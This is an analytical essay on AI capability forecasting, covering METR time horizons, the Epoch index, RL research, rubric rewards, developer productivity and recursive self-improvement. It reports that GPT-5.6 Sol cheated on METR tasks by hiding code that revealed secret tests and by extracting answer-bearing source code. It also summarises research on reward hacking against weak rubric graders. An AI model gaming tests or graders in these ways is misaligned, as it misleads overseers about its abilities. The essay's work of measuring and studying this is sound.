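
The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Before the newest models came out, one of the method's main authors had already complained in a January note, METR (2026), that people overstated the precision of the measurements.

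The trouble became plain with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. On one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests, and on another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
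|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. In mid-November, Globaia's chart of METR's time horizons still ended in April.

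### The gap between half the time and most of the time

Under Ord's half-life model, the 50% horizon is about 3.1 times the 80% horizon, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came fairly close to that ratio. On METR's older suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a ratio of nearly 11. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold, while the 80% horizon did not quite double. Opus 4.6 reached about 70 minutes at 80%, a large improvement but only a tenth of its 50% horizon.

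The difference matters most for work that has to be right nearly every time. Starting from Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 289 minutes, the half-life model predicts that it could do four-minute tasks with 99% reliability. METR's fitted curve, extended to the same level, predicts seven seconds. Both figures are extrapolations, because METR doesn't report 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

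Part of the gap comes from the method, because errors in the human times and occasional failures on trivial tasks both flatten the curve. After METR's adjustment for noisy times, the ratio for Opus 4.6 falls from about 10 to 6, or to about 5 if all models are also given the same slope. The rest of the gap probably arises because a model always passes some tasks and always fails others. METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed about another third.

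This undermines the most hopeful conclusion drawn from the arithmetic on long tasks, that a small drop in the error rate greatly increases the length of task a model can complete at every level of reliability. A model can double its 50% horizon by learning some kinds of task it always failed before, without making fewer errors on the others. METR says the trends at 50% and 80% have been very similar over the whole series, so the gap need not keep widening. But a forecast of dependable agents should start from the 80% horizon, which is much shorter.

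### Why a leap on one benchmark proves little about speed

Single benchmarks seem to show far more dramatic progress. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 98% on Tier 4. Yet Globaia's chart for November gives 52% as the best FrontierMath score. The most likely reason is that the two figures refer to different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a corrected set of 43 problems, after an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Correcting a wrong answer key can raise a model's score without any change in the model, so the change in scores from the old set to the new one reflects both progress and corrections.

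Even on a fixed set of problems, steady progress can look like a breakthrough followed by a plateau. Suppose a model's chance of solving a typical problem follows the same S-shaped curve σ that METR uses, and its ability rises by one unit every few months. If its ability starts three units below the difficulty of the test, its successive scores would be 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The score rises by 23 points per step in the middle of the series but by only 7 in the last step.

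A score near 100% shows that a model can solve problems earlier models could not, provided it hadn't seen the answers. For Astra, that means nearly every problem in a set written to be very hard for specialists. The score can't show how much harder the problems could be before the model failed, or whether the model could choose a worthwhile problem itself.

ARC-AGI has changed even more between versions. The first version consisted of visual puzzles, on which Globaia reports that the best score rose from 18% to 98.5%. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games whose rules and goals the player must discover. Because the tasks differ, a high score on the first version and a low score on ARC-AGI-3 can't be treated as parts of a single trend.

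### An index that outlasts its tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index is meant to get around these ceilings. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, describes the method, which estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together on one scale. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that share tests with them, much as chess players who have never met can be ranked through common opponents. Epoch arbitrarily sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

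Epoch tested whether progress had sped up by fitting two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to the 17 models out of 149 that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. The best-fitting breakpoint was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, and the 90% interval for the ratio of the two slopes is 1.3 to 3.1. In 2,000 resampled datasets, two lines fit better than one in 80% to 90% of cases, depending on how heavily Epoch penalised the extra line. This is decent evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence that it did so at a particular date. Epoch did not compare the two lines with a curve that steepens gradually.

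There may have been a second speed-up since. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Anthropic's models improved by about 15 points a year on the company's own version of the Epoch index before October 2025, and by about 29 points a year since. METR estimates the ratio between these rates at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

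When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. This lower figure is closer to the truth if Anthropic trailed the frontier in 2025 and then partly caught up, but it is too low if other companies tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but argues that the internal models rule this out. Outsiders can't easily check his claim, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

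Epoch's index gives a rough independent comparison. Its best score rose from 132 in May 2024 to 150 in August 2025, or about 15 points a year, and then to 174 in November 2026, or about 19 points a year. The second rate is about 1.3 times the first, close to METR's figure for all developers. Some of the speed-up comes from a single record in November 2026, and Epoch's regular refitting can shift scores by a few points. Because the consensus is about the whole field, 1.3 or 1.4 seems a better figure for testing it than Anthropic's 1.9.

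### Did reasoning models cause the break?

The speed-up seems to have started too early for the combination of the three to have caused it. Epoch dates the break to April 2024, five months before the release of o1-preview, and even the late end of its 90% interval, 19 August, falls before that release.

But Epoch's method requires the two lines to meet, which can date a break too early. Suppose the record rises by s₁ points a year, jumps by J points when a new kind of model arrives, and then rises by a faster s₂ points a year. The second line, extended backwards, crosses the first J / (s₂ − s₁) years before the jump. With Epoch's slopes, a jump of just three points in September 2024 would put the crossing in April. So the dates can't show whether reasoning models caused the speed-up.

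The individual scores are more informative:

| Model | Date | Score | Reasoning model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | No |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.3 | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | May 2024 | 132.3 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | No |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 135.2 | Yes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 134.1 | No |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | Yes |

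The record barely moved for a year after GPT-4, then rose five points in the six weeks after GPT-4 Turbo, without help from reasoning models. In September, o1-preview scored 5.2 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 2.9 more than the record set by Gemini 1.5 Pro. At the old pace, the record would have risen about 2.5 points in that time anyway. A month later, Anthropic's update to its ordinary model came within about a point of o1-preview. Only the full o1, in December, clearly departed from the old trend, adding seven points in three months. All these scores have wide margins of error (nearly ten points for o1-preview), so the details could easily be wrong.

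METR's horizons fit a later date. Epoch found a break in them too, in October 2024, with progress about 40% faster afterwards.

A later analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), dropped the requirement that the lines meet. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well they predicted the rest. On three of four measures (the index, METR's horizons and a set of mathematics tests), separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well.

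The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working machine-learning code, with no outside tools. The result is what one would expect if reasoning needs tools and repeated feedback to be effective, as the theory of the combination suggests. But Epoch also offers a simpler explanation, that developers have not aimed recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in pace could have occurred without being visible in it.

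### Scale and reasoning compared

Epoch cautions that reinforcement learning, longer written reasoning and the amount of computing used to run models all grew together. Comparing pairs of related models helps a little to separate the effect of reasoning from that of scale. The differences below come from Epoch's index.

| Comparison | Gain in points | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its "Thinking" version | 1.1 | Reasoning |
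| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 2.8 | Reasoning |
| Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking | 4.7 | Reasoning, plus four months |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 | 7.3 | Scale |

The models in each pair differ in more than the factor being compared. The V3 in the table is a later version than the one DeepSeek used to build R1, and GPT-4.5 differed from GPT-4o in more than size. Still, adding reasoning to a finished model raised scores by only one to five points in these pairs. From April 2024 to November 2025 the record rose 26.7 points, about 13 more than the old trend would have given. Adding reasoning accounts for roughly a third of that excess at most.

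Most of the rest presumably came from whatever improved each new reasoning model so much over the last, and more reinforcement learning is the obvious candidate. But ordinary models improved too. The non-reasoning version of Kimi K2 scored 13 points above the record from 15 months earlier, in April 2024. Even this gain isn't purely due to scale, because developers can train ordinary models on text written by reasoning models.

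Scale alone would explain faster progress only if computing power had begun to grow faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up at Anthropic since late 2025. METR attributes most of the speed-up by October 2026 to the use of AI in research, but that claim needs separate evidence.

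### What the harness adds

The growth in METR's time horizons from minutes to hours came almost entirely from the models rather than from better harnesses. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR ran most models in the same harness, with slight changes for o1. When METR moved its tests to different software in January 2026, the horizon on the new tasks went from 56 to 57 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 116 to 119 minutes for o3. However, developers had by then trained those models to work in harnesses.

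Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest nearly the opposite. The non-profit ARC Prize runs each model in a standard harness so that results from different companies are comparable. In this harness, the model chooses what notes to keep. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports results from a second harness, which uses OpenAI's context management to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and to condense long histories instead of losing them.

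| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the harness raised the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by more than 61 points with reasoning off. Much of what looked like a lack of intelligence in the standard harness was forgetting. The best run in the second harness also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

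This means comparisons between models can easily mislead. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, many reports set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only the second figure came from the standard harness. On that harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 30.2% and Astra 62.7%, so the models did improve very quickly. Of the 92 points between the two headline figures, 55 came from the change of model and 37 from the change of harness.

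OpenAI had earlier tested the same two features on GPT-5.6 Sol, using the benchmark's public games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a rise from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. OpenAI turned on both features together, so the scores don't show how much each contributed. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its own software. This vendor figure deserves caution, but it is consistent with OpenAI's result.

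The Astra table also comes closest here to testing whether reasoning and harness strengthen each other. If they did, extra reasoning should help more in the better harness. Going from no reasoning to maximum effort added 27.5 points in the standard harness and only 1.9 in the better one. But the model already scored 96.7% in the better harness without reasoning, so it had too little room to improve for any mutual strengthening to show. Under the "none" setting, the model also still has its reasoning training and is only told not to think at length before it moves. A proper test would need harder games and a version of the model from before its reasoning training, run in both harnesses.

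## Do gains on checkable tasks carry over to other work?

Reasoning training works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check whether an answer is right. Most work can't be checked this way. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes three features that many valuable tasks share: no program can judge the overall quality, the result has to meet several requirements at once, and many different results would be acceptable. A lesson plan, for example, has all three. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of requests to language models are open-ended in this way, including requests for advice, explanations and creative writing.

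The San Francisco Consensus is right only if gains on checkable tasks extend to other work. The skills might transfer, or developers might find a reward that works without an answer key. Both routes depend on what reinforcement learning teaches. If it only brings out abilities the model already had, it can't do much for a kind of work the model never learned.

### Does reinforcement learning teach anything new?

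Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k. A model attempts each problem k times, and the problem counts as solved if any attempt is right. For a problem that the model gets right with probability p on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy. With k in the hundreds it shows roughly which problems the model can solve at all. Training can improve one while making the other worse, as in this invented example with two problems:

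| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 1% | 3% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems at k = 1, but the untrained ones overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an untrained 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than its trained version. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

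A model with hundreds of attempts might guess the right answer, so the researchers read the reasoning on the hardest problems. They checked 25 school mathematics problems that the untrained model rarely got right and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the results on code, which had to pass a whole set of tests.

Distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one, did enlarge the set of problems a model could solve. So these small models could learn to solve new problems, but not from this kind of reward. Yue and colleagues acknowledged that larger training runs, better exploration or practice with tools over many turns might change the result.

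If they are right, reasoning training draws on a limited stock of abilities from pretraining, and its gains should run out. But greater reliability can look like a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains new abilities with the same arithmetic by which small gains in reliability let an agent complete longer tasks. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 90%, the model solves the problem on 12% of single attempts. It has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that in practice it couldn't solve before.

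Other replies dispute the result itself. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. It argues that ordinary pass@k overstates untrained models' ability because they often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning. The hand check by Yue and colleagues partly answers this objection, but it covered only a few dozen problems. The stricter count also has a weakness, because another language model judged the reasoning.

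The clearest counterexample comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote puzzles about sorting robots in a programming language invented for the purpose, so no model's pretraining text could have included solutions. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because no attempt succeeded, so there was nothing to reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, and later rewarded only complete solutions. The model succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 more training steps, then suddenly learned the key strategy and was eventually able to solve all the puzzles.

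Sun and colleagues also describe an earlier method, ProRL, which made progress on letter puzzles that the untrained model did badly on. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that works from images never solved mazes of five or more steps with at least two turns before training, even in 512 attempts. Training let it solve about 10% of the two-turn mazes, which is a modest new ability by the pass@k test.

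*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and a different Yue, 2025) offers a way to reconcile these results. The researchers built tiny models of 100 million parameters and controlled everything in their pretraining, which consisted of arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems in that range made the models more accurate but did not raise pass@128. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, did raise pass@128 on harder problems, by up to 42%. Training on much harder problems failed. On this account, Yue and colleagues found no new abilities because they tested familiar kinds of mathematics and code, where pretraining had left little for reinforcement learning to add.

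Two papers from June 2026 look at how the training goes wrong. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a typical training run makes eight attempts at each problem. One success in eight suggests that the model has about a 1/8 chance of solving the problem on each attempt, and at that rate pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. More practice on the problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it narrows the range of approaches the model tries, so the model stops finding rare solutions to other problems. In their experiment, pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

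Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the untrained model had failed 256 times became solvable during training. Luck could explain part of this, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing it 256 times in a row. Luck is a less likely explanation for another of their results. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the untrained model's on difficult benchmarks.

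*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. The researchers identified the problems at the edge of each model's ability, gave the model worked solutions to 20 of them, and then ran reinforcement learning. They repeated the process three times. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary training lowered it by half a point. But the worked solutions came from a teacher, and Yue and colleagues had already said that learning from a stronger teacher adds new abilities.

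### What practice with tools adds

Yue and colleagues had suggested that practice with tools might achieve what reinforcement learning on plain mathematics had not. Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and a search tool in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026). Some questions required two searches in sequence, because the model needed the first result to know what to look up next. They trained one version of the model by reinforcement learning and another to imitate expert solutions, both on the same 200 problems. The table shows how many problems out of 100 each version solved at least once in 64 attempts.

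| Task | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues call the last row a real expansion of ability, but the numbers are too small to be sure. With reinforcement learning, the model gained five sequential problems and lost one, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time. The comparison with imitation is stronger, since nine problems were solved only by the reinforcement-learning version and one only by the imitation version. This fits the theory that acting and learning from the results help each other, and the model was trained to act, unlike the prompted models in the early ReAct tests.

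All these experiments used models far smaller than frontier models, and the frontier laboratories use much more reinforcement learning. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the hardest FrontierMath problems doesn't show how much of its skill came from pretraining and how much from rewards. That split doesn't matter to the forecast as long as both keep improving, but the forecast requires the skills to be useful outside the tasks used to train them.

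### How far the skills travel

The mathematics row in the table shows that gains don't always carry over, since practice at searching made the model neither better nor worse at mathematics. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) tested the other direction by comparing models trained only on mathematics on other skills. Reinforcement learning damaged those skills less than supervised training did, but the gains outside mathematics were small.

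*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026), from November, distinguishes choosing a strategy from executing it. The researchers trained two versions of a model on synthetic puzzles and tested them on mathematics that neither had practised. Both improved on average. One was better at long mechanical calculation, and the other was better at recognising a problem's structure, which helped on five harder benchmarks. The researchers concluded that a general preference for looking at a problem's structure had carried over to mathematics, but that executing the solution still took practice in mathematics.

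Sun and colleagues found a similar limit with programs that simulate bouncing balls. Models trained separately on rotating boxes and rotating balls could often handle both together, but they did badly when a problem needed a different idea, such as noticing that special starting conditions make the motion repeat forever. In Zhang, Neubig and Yue's experiment, reinforcement learning carried arithmetic over to a new setting only if that setting had appeared in pretraining, though 1% of the pretraining data was enough.

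That last result supports the consensus more than it may seem to, because pretraining text covers nearly every occupation, at least thinly, so a lawyer's or a nurse's work probably clears something like the 1% threshold. But the experiment also included the new setting in the reinforcement learning, with answers that a program could check. To train a model on a nurse's work in the same way, someone would have to supply the reward.

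### Rewards without an answer key

The usual substitute for a checkable answer is a rubric, a list of criteria that another language model uses to grade each response. This approach assumes that judging a response is easier than producing one. Motwani and colleagues tested that assumption by having a small model, Qwen3-4B, pick the best of several stories it had written. A much stronger model, GPT-5.2, rated the chosen story above a single draft more than half the time, and did so more often as the number of drafts to choose from increased.

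They then trained the model on fiction, using an unchanging copy of Qwen3-4B as the judge. The copy compared two stories on one criterion at a time instead of scoring them. Every 100 steps the researchers added a new criterion and gave it half the total weight, so that the model couldn't rely on tricks that satisfied a fixed list. On one fiction benchmark, the trained model beat the original in 73.9% of comparisons with the changing rubric, compared with 57.5% with an ordinary one. It also kept improving past 1,000 steps with the changing rubric, while the ordinary method levelled off after a few hundred. Human readers preferred stories from the model trained with the changing rubric to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

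This is real progress on work without a right answer, and it needed no human grading during training. But it shows only that a small model improved, not that it writes as well as a good author. On another writing benchmark, the model scored 77.0 before training, 80.3 after training with the ordinary rubric, and 80.9 with the changing one, so changing the rubric added very little there.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Scale AI, which supplies training data, reports a less favourable result. The researchers trained a model on medical and scientific questions and compared the grader's scores with those of a panel of three frontier models. With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the training scores rose sharply while the panel's scores soon stopped improving. Among the criteria that the grader had begun to credit, the share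 that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. A typical mistake by the grader was to give full credit when the answer met only half of a two-part criterion.

A stronger grader reduced these shares to between 15% and 28%, and they did not grow during training. But the judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric and the untrained model's when they didn't. The trained model had become more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. It had learned to include everything in the rubric, which didn't cover accuracy well enough.

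That result also bears on the medical findings of Motwani and colleagues. Their method improved scores by 14.6% on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, but HealthBench itself uses rubrics written by doctors. The human preference for the stories is better evidence, because those readers could dislike a story for reasons not in any rubric.

Developers can improve rubrics. Tian and colleagues, for example, revise the criteria during training as the model comes to satisfy some of them completely. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which a mixture of checkable and rubric rewards did better than either alone. So developers seem able to reduce the reward problem gradually. The problem is hardest where quality depends on what happens later. A grader can use a rubric to check whether a lesson plan includes an exercise on fractions, but finding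 out whether the plan teaches fractions requires using it with a class for some weeks.

### What happened to working programmers

Programming should be the easiest case, since so much of it is checkable. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites randomised trials in which developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI. But a later trial on real projects, described in METR (2026), found that AI slowed developers down. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from large open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They expected AI to make them faster, but they took 19% longer with it (95% interval 2% to 39%).

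METR began a new experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. Returning developers took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, but both confidence intervals include no effect. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do even some of their tasks without AI. If these are the people who benefit most, the measured speed-up is too low. METR thinks developers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

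The best evidence on later models comes from He and colleagues' own study, which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026, a period that includes the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer had set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer within a year. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

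That rise also reflects everything else that changed at the company, so he and his colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to other developers in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, give increases of roughly 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. The researchers argue that these methods wrongly attribute some of AI's effect to general changes over time. The company welcomed AI and put no limit on its use, so the 46% figure is probably closer to the top of the range across companies than to the average.

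The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance. These figures don't measure whether the extra code was worth having, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

The gain was also larger in newer code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, where the effect could be zero. The newer code also used more modern languages, which may explain some of the difference. But old code is full of decisions that nobody wrote down, so a model can pass every test and still break a convention that the tests don't cover. METR's first trial also used mature projects.

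Checking became the bottleneck, as the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer left a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, so there was no sudden fall in quality, but that measure would miss code that works now but will be hard to maintain. If this happens in programming, where tests catch many errors, faster drafting may save less time in work where a person has to read every word.

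These studies show how much faster test scores can rise than useful output. METR's time horizons roughly tripled between o3 in April 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 that November, but the company's records show no sign of a similar jump in completed work. He and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the three model releases from the general increase in use. The studies also don't show how much AI helps a teacher or a laboratory technician.

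### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argues that the main thing models lack is continual learning. A new employee becomes valuable over months by picking up how the organisation works and learning from small mistakes, whereas a language model starts each session with the same weights. Patel compares using one to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and writing better instructions for the next student. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, makes a similar case and expects good agents to take about a decade. He also considers reinforcement learning inefficient, because a single reward at the end of a long attempt strengthens the bad steps along with the good ones.

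The best reply is that a model may not need to change its weights if it can keep good notes. Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games jumped once its harness managed context better, which supports this. But a game is short, and its rules don't depend on what a manager said months earlier. Patel's argument would predict the weak gains in old code. Output at the software company kept rising for months after people adopted AI, but the data don't rule out that the people, rather than the AI, were learning.

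Patel's objection is consistent with a sudden change. If someone solved continual learning, every copy of a model could share what any copy had learned at work. He therefore disagrees with the San Francisco Consensus more about timing than about how large the effects could be.

### Learning from text

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, object to starting from language models. LeCun argues that text contains too little of what a child learns by watching and handling things, and that an intelligent system needs a model of the world learned from richer data such as video. Sutton argues that language models learn what a person would say next, whereas an animal learns from what happens after it acts.

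Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards partly answers Sutton's objection, because the model does learn from the consequences of its attempts. The puzzles in the invented programming language are good evidence of this, since the model mastered a strategy that no text had taught it. Sutton could fairly reply that the researchers had to build the environment and its tests, and that the model stops learning when training ends. The results on transfer also partly support him, because what models learn in one environment often doesn't carry over to others.

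LeCun's objection is harder to test with this evidence, because nearly all of it concerns text. The maze experiment suggests that training can improve spatial reasoning, but only from about two steps to six. His argument is stronger against the claim that AI will soon do most human work than against the claim that AI will speed up its own development, since AI research takes place mostly on computers.

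### Unreliability and slow adoption

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks fail unpredictably on cases unlike their training data, and that larger models won't fix this. The near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath count against a strong version of the claim, because both tests were built to be unfamiliar. But they don't show that the models are reliable. The best models' 80% time horizons are still far shorter than their 50% ones, and the medical answers that became more complete but less accurate are the kind of failure Marcus worries about. His critics can reply that people are unreliable too, and that organisations manage this by checking work. The software company also relied on checks, but it ended up with more code than its staff could review.

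Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for calling AI a "normal technology", focus instead on adoption. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, because organisations have to redesign their work around a new technology, as factories did with electricity. They could be entirely right and the capability forecast could still come true. If a hospital takes ten years to approve an AI system, the delay is evidence of how slowly hospitals adopt technology, not of what AI can do.

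If slow adoption is the obstacle, people who already have the tools and want to use them should see large gains. The developers in METR's 2025 trial used the tools and got slower, so that result has to reflect the limits of the models, or of the developers' skill with them, rather than slow adoption. The software company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI by the end, yet the effect in old code was small, which also looks more like a limit on ability. The shortage of reviewers is closer to the kind of obstacle Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, although a model whose work needed no review would remove it.

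Slow adoption can still limit how capable models become. If models need experience of real work to get better at it, they will improve more slowly at the work done in hospitals and schools that don't let them in. This matters least for AI research, because the laboratories are the first to use their own models.

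## Is AI speeding up AI research?

AI is probably speeding up AI research, but by much less than the growth in agents' activity suggests. In the best published calculation, from September 2026, the feedback from better AI to faster research is a little over half as strong as it would need to be for progress to keep accelerating by itself. That result could easily be wrong, because it depends on how fast AI software has been improving, which estimates put at from less than threefold to tenfold a year.

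### What Schmidt's illustration assumes

In Schmidt's illustration, as The Singju Post transcribes it, progress takes off once a company with a thousand AI researchers adds a million AI agents, limited only by electricity. This requires four things. First, the agents must do the whole job, including deciding what is worth trying. If they could only write code, the thousand humans would have to think up and judge a million experiments. Second, more agents must produce more progress. Copies of one model may keep having the same idea, and extra agents can't shorten an experiment that takes a month to run. Third, electricity must be the only scarce input, although experiments also use chips. Fourth, the agents must get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find.

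### The growth model

Economists have a standard way to handle the last of these conditions. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how little computing power it needs to reach a given ability, and let R be research effort. The software then improves at the proportional rate

(dA/dt) / A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c only sets the units. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra effort speeds up progress, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better. With a fixed staff, progress slows. But if AI does the research, R grows with A. In the simplest case R is proportional to A, so the rate of improvement is proportional to A^(λ−β), and progress accelerates only if λ/β is greater than 1.

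The table sets β at 1 and supposes that the first doubling of A takes a year.

| λ | Each doubling takes, relative to the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | The same time | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 20 years |

At λ = 1.2, the software would become infinitely good after 7.7 years, so the formula has to fail before then. At λ = 0.8, each doubling would still take longer than the one before, even in a laboratory with no human researchers left. The laboratory might get a large jump when the agents first arrived, because R would rise suddenly, but the jump would not sustain itself. Fully automating AI research is therefore not enough for a runaway, though people often equate the two.

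### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out which case describes AI today. They didn't assume that research effort rises in step with software. Instead they multiplied three numbers, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1:

- λ/β, the return to research
- the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
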